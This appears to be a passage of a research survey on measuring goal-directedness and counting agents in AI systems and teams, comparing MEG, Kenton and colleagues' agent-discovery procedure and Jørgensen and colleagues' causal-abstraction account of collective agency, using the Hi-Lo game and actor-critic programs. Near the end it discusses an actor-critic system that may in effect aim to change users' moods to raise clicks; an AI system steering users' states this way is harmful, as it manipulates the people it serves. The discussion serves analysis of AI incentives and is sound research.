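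*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out a version of this well-known problem by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah: any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't make behavior goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which still maximizes some utility function. MEG rules out the most trivial case, a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Such a function scores 0 because no choice affects its value. A function made to fit the behavior is a bigger problem because it predicts the behavior perfectly.

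The method of Orseau and colleagues has the same weakness. If we replace the shared reward with four equally likely goals, one for each joint action, the odds after ten rounds of (0,0) change from 2,300 to 1 in favor of a device to 6.5 to 1 in favor of an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to exclude the system's own actions from the target variables, which are the variables the utility function can depend on. If the mouse's utility can depend only on whether it gets the cheese, there are just three possibilities: it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. This restriction works less well in Hi-Lo. If the team's utility can depend only on the reward, we can still say that the pair wants a reward of exactly 1. Only (0,0) gives that reward, so the team again scores 1.386. We could also require that more reward is never worse. But a utility function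 that rates rewards of 1 and 2 as equally good meets this requirement, and the team then scores 0.693 at (0,0).

Their other remedy is to penalize complex utility functions. This helps when behavior is long and varied, because a function made to fit every move would be about as complicated as a list of the moves. The penalty does little in Hi-Lo, because "(0,0) is best" is as short as "(1,1) is best".

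Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead measure how much more likely a decision rule is to arise from optimizing a randomly drawn reward than from drawing a rule at random. They also try sparse rewards, which are nearly zero in most situations and so favor rules that plan ahead. This measure cannot help in a single round of Hi-Lo either, because a random reward is equally likely to be highest at any of the four joint actions, which gives every constant choice a ratio of 1.

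So if we only have a record of (0,0), we can't tell whether the pair wants 2 and fails to get it or wants 1 and succeeds. We would need other evidence, such as what the pair does after someone changes the payoffs and lets it adapt.

### Behavior outside the observed conditions

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior only in the conditions where the observer scored it. Two decision rules that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them into different surroundings. A goal may also predict well only because it correlates with the true goal. They suggest that interventions might distinguish the true goal from the correlated one, but leave this to future work.

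*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that prediction can fail even when the observer knows the goal. In its example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The system and the observer both know exactly how each treatment works out for the system's usual patients. The system then has to choose for new patients, who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything seen so far. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system relies on, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

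They also prove when an observer can rule out at least one choice in the new conditions. Roughly, this is easier if those conditions were already common in the observed data. For a team, the observer would need to know what each member believes about the others as well as about the world. The observer can learn little from a long record of (1,1) about what either player would do if the other started to play 0.

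### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They begin with a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. They conclude that MEG's definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed toward anything it cannot influence.

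But MEG gives this mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. The behaviors do score equally, but only because none of them provides evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The mouse may well want cheese, but the grid contains none, so we would have to add some to find out.

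In a variant, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Its MEG score is 0, because all decision rules yield the same utility and the maximum entropy policy set therefore contains only the most random one. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on what it means to affect a utility function, but the definition of MEG already settles this case. Each member also scores 0 in Hi-Lo's mixed equilibrium, despite playing a best response, because both actions yield the same utility on average.

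Rajcic and Søgaard next object that, without precise definitions, it is generally hard to distinguish one goal from another that adds a further condition. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later?

MacDermott and colleagues' results support this objection. They prove that if an agent's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. MEG therefore cannot show that the agent wants the end rather than the means. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region in a grid while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the region from one square to three, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, although the agent still behaved optimally. The score for the best-fitting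 utility function stayed above 30, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal predicted better.

The objection shows that a record of behavior often fits several goals, but not that those goals are all equally good, since further tests can distinguish some of them. For example, someone could swap the cheese for another food or delay the meal. Other pairs of goals may always predict the same behavior in practice, in which case choosing between them makes no difference to prediction.

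The objection most relevant to teams involves two mice that both smell the cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same time. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the causal graph then contains cycles, so the usual way of calculating probabilities no longer works. In a competitive version, a mouse that sees the other move away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In the cooperative version, both mice benefit no matter which one finds the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that one mouse's utility doesn't depend on the other's decision, which seems backwards. If one mouse benefits when the other finds the cheese, its utility depends on what the other does, as in Hi-Lo.

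The rest of the argument has replies too. If the mice move simultaneously, neither move can respond to the other. If each mouse responds to the other's previous move, we can draw the moves in time order and the cycle disappears. The mice's strategies still depend on each other, but an observer who has recorded both mice doesn't need to solve the game. We can score one mouse by holding the other's decision rule fixed, as in the Hi-Lo calculation, though this score doesn't show what the mice would do if both changed their rules together. A quantity that is too hard to compute may still be objective. For example, perfect play in chess is well defined, although nobody can compute it.

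Drawing on Dennett, Rajcic and Søgaard argue more broadly that if several interpretations of a system can predict equally well, a score describes the relation between the system and the model used to study it, rather than a property of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that judgments of agency depend on a reference frame, which consists of where we draw a system's boundary, which causal variables we choose, and what we count as a meaningful goal and as adapting to inputs. But they suggest that predictive power could help us choose between frames, which would make the choice less arbitrary.

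*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of a system, and proposes a necessary condition based on how the system processes information. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also starts from Dennett's criterion but argues that if it is useful to treat a system as an agent, that is good evidence that it really is one. Everitt and colleagues found that language models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on four tasks, which would be surprising if the scores reflected only the observer's choices.

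In practice the two sides differ little. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, and they recommend simulating many interacting agents to see how goal-directed behavior arises. The Hi-Lo scores give their view some support, since the same pair at (0,0) scored 0, 0.044 or 0.31 depending on how we represented its joint choice. But anyone who makes the same modeling choices will get the same number. With the shared reward as the goal, a pair at (1,1) also scores far higher than the pair at (0,0) in all three representations.

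## Testing which decision rules adapt to changed consequences

Two players who always play (0,0) in Hi-Lo may want the reward but be stuck, or they may have a habit of playing 0. One way to find out is to change what their actions lead to and see whether they respond. Kenton and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) define an agent this way, as a system that would change its decision rule if its actions affected the world differently.

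The definition excludes behavior that is optimal by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for blocking the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues contrast their test with the one by Orseau and colleagues, which uses only what a system actually does and so might classify the rock as an agent. That test also couldn't distinguish a member's habit of playing 0 in Hi-Lo from a best response. Even a player with only two options can show whether it adapts when the consequences change.

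### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's first example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

A mouse that chooses right can succeed by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is

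pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If someone moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two chances swap and the mouse should start choosing left. The same is true if the ice gets so slippery that p = 0.25. But if both change together, choosing right again succeeds 70% of the time and the mouse has no reason to adapt. An experimenter therefore has to vary one thing at a time, and keep each change in place long enough for the mouse to learn about it.

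The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only because that affects whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter can check this by making position irrelevant, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse goes. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice.

### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues' procedure generalizes this reasoning. It starts with a list of variables, each with a mechanism that determines how the variable depends on its causes. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule.

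1. Draw the edges. Leave one mechanism free and fix all the others. Then vary the fixed ones one at a time, and draw an arrow to the free mechanism from each one that makes it change.
2. Mark the terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests. V's mechanism must still respond when W no longer affects anything else, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything else.
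3. Label the variables. If a terminal arrow points to a variable's mechanism, the variable is a decision. If a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, it is a utility.
4. Group them into agents. Decisions and utilities that are connected by terminal arrows, directly or through a chain of them, belong to the same agent.

The first test in step 2 separates what an agent wants from what it merely uses. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule passes this test, but the arrow from the ice fails. The second test checks whether the agent responds as it does because of the effects its response will have. If the mouse's choice had no influence on where it went, the cheese's location should no longer affect its decision rule.

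Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the procedure correctly identifies the decisions, utilities and agents. Four of the assumptions are roughly that agents always play best responses, that they break ties the same way every time, that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The other, Assumption 1, is that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent. They assume this partly because no experiment could distinguish a single agent that made two unconnected sets of decisions from two agents.

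Step 4 works well for an agent that acts more than once. In one of the paper's examples, a program makes two decisions in a row, and a human can override each one. Both decisions serve the same utility, so the procedure correctly assigns them to one agent. The procedure identifies two agents when two parts of a system have different utilities, as in the actor-critic programs mentioned earlier.

### Two members with one utility

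The same step causes trouble when two agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues discuss the assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human without knowing the human's preference. The human knows the preference and makes two decisions. The robot also makes two decisions, based on what it has seen the human do. All four decisions affect one shared utility.

The procedure assigns all four decisions in the assistance game to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect, since the game has two agents. They believe the arrows are right and the error is in the grouping step, which relies on Assumption 1. The assumption fails in this game because one connected group contains the decisions of both agents.

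Hi-Lo gives the same result. Suppose the experimenter fixes the second player's choice at 1 and changes the payoffs so that (0,1) pays 3. The first player, who was choosing 1 to get 2, will switch to 0, so the reward has an arrow to the first player's decision rule. The arrow is terminal because the reward affects nothing else in the model and the player would stop responding if their choice no longer affected the reward. The reward has a matching arrow to the second player's decision rule. Each player also responds to the other's decision rule, but only because of the reward, so those arrows are not terminal. Both decisions are connected to the same utility, so the procedure finds one agent.

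The test finds one agent whether the pair normally plays (0,0) or (1,1). Every experiment leaves only one mechanism free, so the second player cannot adapt whenever the first can. The pair therefore cannot settle on an equilibrium during the test, and the one it usually plays does not affect the arrows.

Even apart from Assumption 1, the correctness proof doesn't strictly cover Hi-Lo. Kenton and colleagues assume that the model's equations have exactly one solution under every intervention, but Hi-Lo has several equilibria. The procedure can still be carried out because, when one player's rule is fixed at 0 or 1, the other player normally has only one best response.

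### Is one agent the wrong answer?

The answer "one agent" is wrong for some pairs if it means that the team-level description predicts what the pair does. For example, best-responding members can stay at (0,0) when (1,1) has a payoff of 10. The answer also leaves out the main difficulty of the assistance game, which is that the robot has to work out the human's preference from actions the human may have chosen partly to reveal it. A single agent that knew its own preference would not need to infer or reveal it.

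One argument for the verdict is that the experiments don't distinguish separate players from a single controller. Suppose one person controlled both players in Hi-Lo. If the experimenter fixed one action at 0, this controller would set the other to 0, just as a separate player would. The controller would also respond to changed payoffs in the same way, as long as one action stayed fixed. The arrows would be identical in both cases, and Kenton and colleagues' rule would correctly give one agent for the controller. So no method that groups decisions using only these arrows can give the right number of agents in both cases.

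The experimenter could learn more by changing the payoffs while leaving both players free. The procedure doesn't use the results of this intervention to count agents, even though its input includes the results of every possible intervention.

We can also read the verdict more modestly, as grouping decisions that depend on the same reward. This is useful to know about a team, but it doesn't guarantee that the members are on the same side. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin and care only about whether the coins match, one wanting a match and the other a mismatch. If the model has one variable for whether the coins match, that variable has terminal arrows to both decision rules, so the procedure groups the two opponents into one agent. We could give each player a separate utility variable, but Jørgensen and colleagues argue against this when two agents rate the same thing differently,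 because the two variables would be related logically rather than causally.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might repair the grouping step. The condition holds if the arrows between the decision rules that supposedly belong to one agent never form a loop. It normally holds for one person acting twice with a good memory. The best first move depends on what the person plans to do next, but when making the second move, the person remembers what happened and doesn't need to know the rule that produced the first move.

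In Hi-Lo, each player's best choice depends on the other's rule, so the arrows form a loop and the repair would separate the players. It would probably separate the human and the robot too, because the robot needs to know how the human acts on different preferences to interpret what it sees, and the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it.

If the second player in Hi-Lo could see the first player's choice, the loop would disappear. The second player's best rule would be to copy that choice, whatever rule the first player followed. Under the repair, the two players would then count as one agent, which would predict their behavior correctly, because the first player would choose 1 and the second would do the same.

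But the repair would also split the controller who sets both actions at once, because its arrows form the same loop. It would also split the two members in the earlier example who choose efforts toward a target of 10, although the team-level and member-level descriptions of that game make the same predictions. So recall is at best a partial guide to whether a team behaves as one agent.

No one appears to have published such a repair. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm as discovering the presence of agents, given a set of variables and under certain assumptions, which is a weaker claim than counting them. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the grouping step. They treat a utility as a function that can be assigned to each decision rule separately, so two members can have the same utility without becoming one agent. This leaves open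 whether the members also form a collective agent.

### When training adapts and the members do not

Unlike the players discussed so far, the programs in an AI team often cannot change their decision rules, because engineers stop training them before putting them to use. Such a program has a frozen policy, so it fails the test, as the thermostat with the altered heater did.

Suppose two programs learn to play (1,1) in Hi-Lo, and the engineers then freeze them. If the payoff of (1,1) falls to 0.5, both programs still play 1. No change in the payoffs would alter either program's rule, so the procedure draws no arrows from the reward, finds no agents, and returns the verdict "neither", even though the pair has been earning the highest possible reward. If the engineers freeze only one program, the procedure finds one agent, consisting of the other program and the reward.

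If the engineers retrain the pair after every change in the payoffs, the arrows reappear, but they now describe the training process. Kenton and colleagues think the relevant kind of agency often includes this process, and that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The goal of a frozen team may therefore belong to the process that trained it rather than to the team or its members.

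The same distinction between team and members also applies to the training process. One training method might try all four joint actions and keep the best. With a reward of 0.5 for (1,1), it would move the pair to (0,0). Another method might train each program separately against the current version of the other, which could leave the pair at (1,1) because a program that tried 0 alone would get no reward.

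The engineers would see this difference only if they continued training the existing programs. If they restarted with programs that play at random, separate training could also reach (0,0), because against a random partner, choosing 0 yields 0.5 on average and choosing 1 yields only 0.25.

One reader of Kenton and colleagues' online summary objected to treating a system and its creation process together as an agent, because most people think of agents as physical systems and would find the combination counterintuitive. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post about the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant that decides to fight is acting on a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat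 inherits its agency from its designers. He also suggested the term "proper agents" for systems such as humans, which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

We should test the frozen programs if we want to predict how the team will behave if the payoffs change tomorrow, and the training process if we want to predict what the next version of the team will do. MacDermott and colleagues allow for both by treating adaptation as a matter of degree that can happen at different speeds. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

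They also propose measuring how effective the adaptation is, for example by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the actual one. If best-responding members stay at (0,0), which yields 1, when (1,1) yields 10, the team's regret is 9. Each member's regret is 0, because neither could have done better by switching alone. Unlike the count of agents, this measure distinguishes the pair from a single controller.

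Some programs can adapt even though their internal settings are frozen. MacDermott and colleagues point out that language models can learn some things from their instructions. If two such models play Hi-Lo and someone tells both the new payoffs, they may change their choices without retraining. It is hard to say whether their decision rules have changed, because we could say that each has a new rule for playing Hi-Lo or that each still has the same rule, "read the payoffs, then choose".

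Abel and colleagues use this ambiguity to argue that adaptivity depends on a frame of reference. A fixed policy that responds to its inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means responding differently to the same input. For teams, engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether information about the payoffs is part of what the members observe or part of the mechanism that the test changes.

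Everitt replied to Carey that repeated games offer a natural way to draw this line. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Its rule for the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. If we leave the individual rounds out of the model, the rewards appear to influence the rule directly. The same reader who objected to including the creation process noted that an agent capable of reflection can change its rule after a single event. For such an agent, the line between rounds is a less reliable guide.

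### How the choice of variables changes the count

The procedure also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading. If the model contains all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and the correct reading is the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the model leaves out the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer seems to want a particular kind of thermometer.

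In Hi-Lo, the choice of variables affects how many agents there are. The following counts come from applying the procedure to four models of the game.

| Variables in the model | Agents found |
|---|---|
| Each player's choice and one shared reward | One, with two decisions |
| Each player's choice and a separate payment to each player | Two |
| One joint action and one shared reward | One, with one decision |
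| Each player's choice but no reward | None |

The second model assumes that each player cares only about their own payment. The two payments are always equal in the original game, but an experimenter could change just one. Only the player whose payment changed would respond, as long as the other player's rule stayed fixed. If both players responded to both payments, the procedure would again find one agent.

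In the third model, the procedure would find one agent even if two best-responding members chose the joint action, because it requires only that some change in the payoffs would alter the pair's choice. For instance, members who stay at (0,0) when (1,1) has a payoff of 10 would move to (1,0) if that had the payoff of 10 instead, because the first player could make the move alone. A pair can therefore pass the test without always picking the best joint action.

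The fourth model has no agents because nothing in it depends on the players' choices. Each player still responds to the other's rule, but the procedure can't attribute this to any consequence in the model. Kenton has said he expects the way we divide up the variables to affect how many agents there are, but not whether there are any. The fourth model is consistent with this only if the simplified model has to keep the reward or something that leads to it, which the paper requires before its procedure can identify a decision.

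Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' point about variables to support their own wider claim about frames. They use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick to show that a system's boundary is also open to choice, since we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. They call such choices arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof.

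The Hi-Lo models support the claim that the number of agents depends on the frame, but the choice between them need not be arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues' rules for choosing variables include that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each one, and that the value of one should never logically rule out a value of another. Several models of Hi-Lo follow these rules, but they differ in which experiments we can describe with them. With a single variable for the reward, we can't ask what would happen if only one player's payment changed, and with a single variable for the joint action, we can't ask what one player would do if the other's choice were fixed.

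## When one agent can replace the group in a causal model

We can model Hi-Lo with two variables for the players' choices or with a single variable for the joint action. Jørgensen and colleagues define collective agency by comparing such models. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which one rational agent replaces the group, gives the same results as the detailed model of its members, both in ordinary conditions and after interventions.

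### Causal abstraction

The idea that one causal model can stand in for another comes from earlier work without agents. Some past experiments found that raising total blood cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) use this history in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* to show how a simplified model can go wrong. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one harmful to the heart and one protective, and a diet can raise the total by raising either. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore describes several experiments with different results.

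Their definition of a good simplification uses two mappings. τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple model, and ω turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. We can then predict the effect of an intervention either by carrying it out in the detailed model and summarizing the result with τ, or by translating it with ω and carrying it out in the simple model. If both methods always give the same probabilities, the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one.

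In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that this definition is too permissive, partly because a modeller who chooses ω separately from τ can hide important differences between the models. They propose a series of stricter definitions. In the strictest, constructive abstraction, the detailed variables are sorted into groups and each group becomes one variable.

In one of their examples, a campaign tries to influence 99 voters with two advertisements. The simple model replaces the voters with three blocs of 33 and records only each bloc's total and the winner. It agrees with the model of individual voters as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. But if someone makes voter 3 vote in favor, it isn't clear what the corresponding intervention on the bloc totals would be.

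Both papers assume that a model's equations have only one solution after each intervention, once the values of its random variables are fixed. This excludes games like Hi-Lo, but Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to such games.

### Agents relative to a goal

Their definition of an agent starts with a decision rule and its context. The context is everything else in the model that could matter to the choice of rule, namely how the other variables depend on their causes. This includes the other agents' decision rules. In Hi-Lo, the first player's context consists of the second player's rule and the payoff table.

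A rationality relation lists the rules that an agent with a given utility function might adopt in each context. Hammond and colleagues introduced these relations to make explicit what a modeller assumes about how agents choose. For best response, the relation is

R(c) = the set of rules r that maximize E[U | r, c],

where c is the context. Another relation could allow any rule that comes within some small amount of the best. Hammond and colleagues point out that a relation could even have agents minimize their utility, though it would be hard to call them rational.

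A decision-maker is an agent relative to R and U if its rule belongs to R(c) in every context c. For example, a player who plays 0 out of habit gives a best response when the other player chooses 0 but not when the other chooses 1, so the player is not a best-responding agent with the shared reward as its utility.

An agent is non-trivial if it also behaves differently in at least two contexts. This condition excludes Dennett's lectern but little else. For example, a player who always does the opposite of what the other player's rule prescribes is a non-trivial agent relative to a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. We therefore learn nothing from the claim that a team is an agent unless we know which utility function it refers to.

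### Matching the team to its members

To compare a team-level model with a member-level one, Jørgensen and colleagues specify three things:

- An alignment says which member-level variables each team-level variable stands for. No member-level variable can belong to two team-level ones, but some can be left out. In Hi-Lo, the joint action stands for the two players' choices, and the reward stands for itself.
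- Value mappings translate the values of these variables. If the first player chooses d₁ and the second chooses d₂, the joint action is (d₁, d₂).
- Intervention mappings translate changes in decision rules and other mechanisms. A pair of decision rules becomes one joint rule, and a payoff table stays the same. These mappings may leave some interventions without a translation.

The team-level model is an abstraction of the member-level model if

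P_S(M; y)(τ(V)) = P_S(M\*; ω(y))(V\*)

for every intervention y that ω translates, including no intervention at all. Here V stands for the member-level variables and V\* for the team-level ones. S(M; y) is the set of solutions of the member-level model after the intervention, meaning every combination of mechanisms in which each is consistent with the rest. S(M\*; ω(y)) is the corresponding set for the team-level model. Each solution gives a probability distribution over outcomes, so the equation compares two sets of distributions.

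The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the team-level mechanisms has a member-level counterpart. Without this requirement, a team-level model could include situations that no change to the members or their surroundings could produce, and it could assign the team any response in those situations.

The equation covers only interventions that set the rules of all the members in a group or of none. Fixing one player's rule while the other adapts can't be translated, and neither can changing voter 3's vote. Jørgensen and colleagues place no further restrictions on ω because they think any others should depend on the application. A modeller can therefore make a team-level model look better by leaving out interventions that don't fit it. Beckers and Halpern had a similar concern.

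### Hi-Lo under best response

Now suppose both players are best-responding agents with the shared reward as their utility. Without randomized choices, the member-level model of Hi-Lo has two solutions, (0,0) and (1,1), while the team-level model has only (1,1). The abstraction fails because the two models have different sets of distributions.

The models agree about everything else in Hi-Lo. If someone sets both players' rules, for example, both models give the same reward.

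When the members share a reward, the team optimum is always an equilibrium. So, apart from ties, the team-level model never predicts something the members could not do, but it can miss other equilibria. In a two-by-two game with four different payoffs, there is another equilibrium only if the joint action diagonally opposite the best one has a higher payoff than either of the other two. This happens a third of the time if we fill in the table at random.

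In the other two-thirds of tables, a one-agent model predicts exactly what the members do. The abstraction would therefore be valid if it started from one of those tables and ω translated only changes to other tables in this group. "These two players form one agent" would then be true for a limited set of payoff changes. This wouldn't work starting from Hi-Lo, because the equation must also hold when nobody intervenes.

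### What a rule for choosing equilibria would change

Hammond and colleagues choose to compare whole sets of solutions because we often know only that agents will reach some rational outcome, and have no grounds for favoring one over another. They illustrate this with a worker who decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. The game has three kinds of equilibrium, in which the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5. If we see the worker go to university, we can rule out the first, but the other two remain possible.

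They mention other ways to answer a question about a game, such as checking whether something holds in at least one rational outcome, reporting the highest and lowest possible values, or assigning probabilities to the agents' policies. In Hi-Lo, the most the pair could achieve is a reward of 2 in both models, but the least it is sure to achieve is 1 for the members and 2 for the team. If the members reach (1,1) with probability p and (0,0) otherwise, their expected reward is 1 + p, which equals the team's only if p = 1.

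The failure also depends on how the models treat ties. Hammond and colleagues allow an indifferent agent to adopt any of its equally good rules, so a model with one agent can have several solutions. Jørgensen and colleagues instead use functions, which pick one rule in each context. Suppose we allow ties and the team-level model records only whether the players are paid, not how much. An agent that wants only to be paid is then indifferent between (0,0) and (1,1), the members' two solutions. If the payoffs changed so that only mismatches paid, the solutions in both models would become (0,1) and (1,0). Under these assumptions, one agent could replace the pair, but its goal would be "get paid" rather than "get as much as possible". We also couldn't use this model to study what happens when the payoff of (1,1) rises from 2 to 10.

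Adding a rule for selecting equilibria would leave one solution in each model. Whether the abstraction then holds depends on the rule:

- If members always settle on the equilibrium with the highest reward, one agent can replace them in every payoff table without ties. But this assumes what we wanted to find out, namely that the members coordinate as well as a single agent would.
- If members stay at their current equilibrium for as long as it remains one, the abstraction fails, as with the pair that stays at (1,1) when its payoff falls to 0.5. To predict what such a pair will do, we also need to know where it started, which neither model records.

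Reasoning that works in Hi-Lo may fail in other games. Level-1 players, who assume that the other player chooses at random, both choose 1 in Hi-Lo, as a single agent would. But suppose that both players get 10 for (1,1), 9 for (0,0), 8 for (0,1) and nothing for (1,0). The first player expects an average of 8.5 from choosing 0 and 5 from choosing 1, so chooses 0. The second expects 4.5 from choosing 0 and 9 from choosing 1, so chooses 1. The result is (0,1), which gives them 8, while a single agent would choose (1,1) and get 10.

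### Players who act as first movers

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the conclusion about Hi-Lo changes if the players follow first-mover rationality. A first mover chooses as if the other agents will see the choice and respond to it in their own interest, so the player needs a belief model, which describes who the other agents are and what they want.

In Hi-Lo, the first player reasons that choosing 1 will lead the other to choose 1, for a reward of 2, and that choosing 0 will lead the other to choose 0, for a reward of 1. With accurate beliefs about the other player's utility, the first player therefore chooses

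d₁ to maximize max over d₂ of U(d₁, d₂).

The second player reasons the same way. Both choose 1 whatever rule the other actually has, so (1,1) is the only solution. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, the model with one best-responding agent is then a strong abstraction of the pair.

This needs a qualification for ties. If (0,0) and (1,1) both had a payoff of 2, either choice would be optimal for the first player. The first player might choose 0 and the second 1, a combination that yields nothing and that a single agent would never choose.

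The players' beliefs are also only partly accurate. Each is right about what the other wants but wrongly expects the other to respond, when the other is acting as a first mover too. This mistake is harmless in Hi-Lo, because the other player makes the expected choice anyway, but it would hurt the two firms in the earlier example, whose margin is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Each firm would produce 6 units, expecting its rival to adjust, so the margin would fall to zero and neither would earn anything. In equilibrium, each would earn 16. First-mover rationality therefore doesn't always make a group act as one agent.

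Even in Hi-Lo, an experiment could distinguish a pair of first movers from a single agent. Suppose someone fixes the second player's rule at 0. A single agent controlling both players would set the first player's choice to 0 and get 1. But as long as the first player's belief model treats the second as an agent who will respond, a first mover still chooses 1, and the pair gets nothing. A best-responding first player would choose 0, as the single agent would. First movers satisfy the abstraction equation and best responders don't, because the equation covers changes to the payoffs but not this kind of intervention.

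### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues analyze a single-step version of the actor-critic programs mentioned earlier. The actor chooses an action A, which affects a state S, which in turn affects the reward R. The critic supplies a list Q of predicted rewards, one for each action. The actor's utility is the prediction for the action it chooses, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

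Their adaptation test counts both the actor and the critic as agents. If we change how actions affect the state while holding the actor fixed, the critic changes its predictions. The actor doesn't adapt to this change if we hold the critic fixed, because the actor's utility depends only on the critic's predictions. Neither agent has the reward as its utility.

This matters for predicting what such a system will try to influence. Suppose the state is a user's mood, and users in some moods click more. The actor's goal is high predictions and the critic's is accurate ones, but the system as a whole may still aim to change users' moods. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano raised a problem of this kind in 2019. He had drawn a plausible diagram in which only the critic was an agent, and the standard analysis of it implied that the system had no incentive to influence the state or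 the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this conclusion wrong. They also drew a simpler diagram with a single agent that maximizes the reward, and called it an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. Jørgensen and colleagues give the argument for its accuracy.

Let there be two actions and two states, each numbered 0 and 1. After action a, the probability of state 1 is sₐ. The probability of a reward of 1 is r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1, and otherwise the reward is 0. The critic and actor then follow these rules:

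Q(a) = r₀(1 − sₐ) + r₁sₐ

A = 1 if Q(0) ≤ Q(1), and A = 0 otherwise.

The critic's prediction is the average reward for each action, because an average minimizes the expected squared error. If we put the critic's formula into the actor's rule, Q disappears:

A = 1 if r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀ ≤ r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁, and A = 0 otherwise.

A single agent that maximizes expected reward follows the same rule. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 in 20% of cases and action 1 does in 70%, and the chance of a reward is 10% in state 0 and 90% in state 1. The critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two states swap their chances of reward, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0.

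The simpler model keeps the action, state and reward and drops the critic and both utilities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong abstraction of the original and that its one agent is a best responder with the reward as its utility. This agent does have a reason to influence the state. Unlike in Hi-Lo, the two models always have the same number of solutions, because the critic's rule doesn't depend on the actor's, so the two rules don't form a loop.

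That independence comes from an assumption about the critic. Its utility depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes, so any prediction for the other action would also be a best response. Suppose the critic in the original example correctly predicts 0.26 for action 0 but wrongly predicts 0.1 for action 1. The actor chooses action 0, so the mistake is never revealed, and neither part can do better by changing alone. The pair is then stuck, much like players at (0,0). The formula for Q rules this out by making both predictions correct. For a real program, that assumption is reasonable only if the actor tries each action often enough for the critic to learn from it.

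We also can't use the simpler model to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic. We would need the two-agent model for that.

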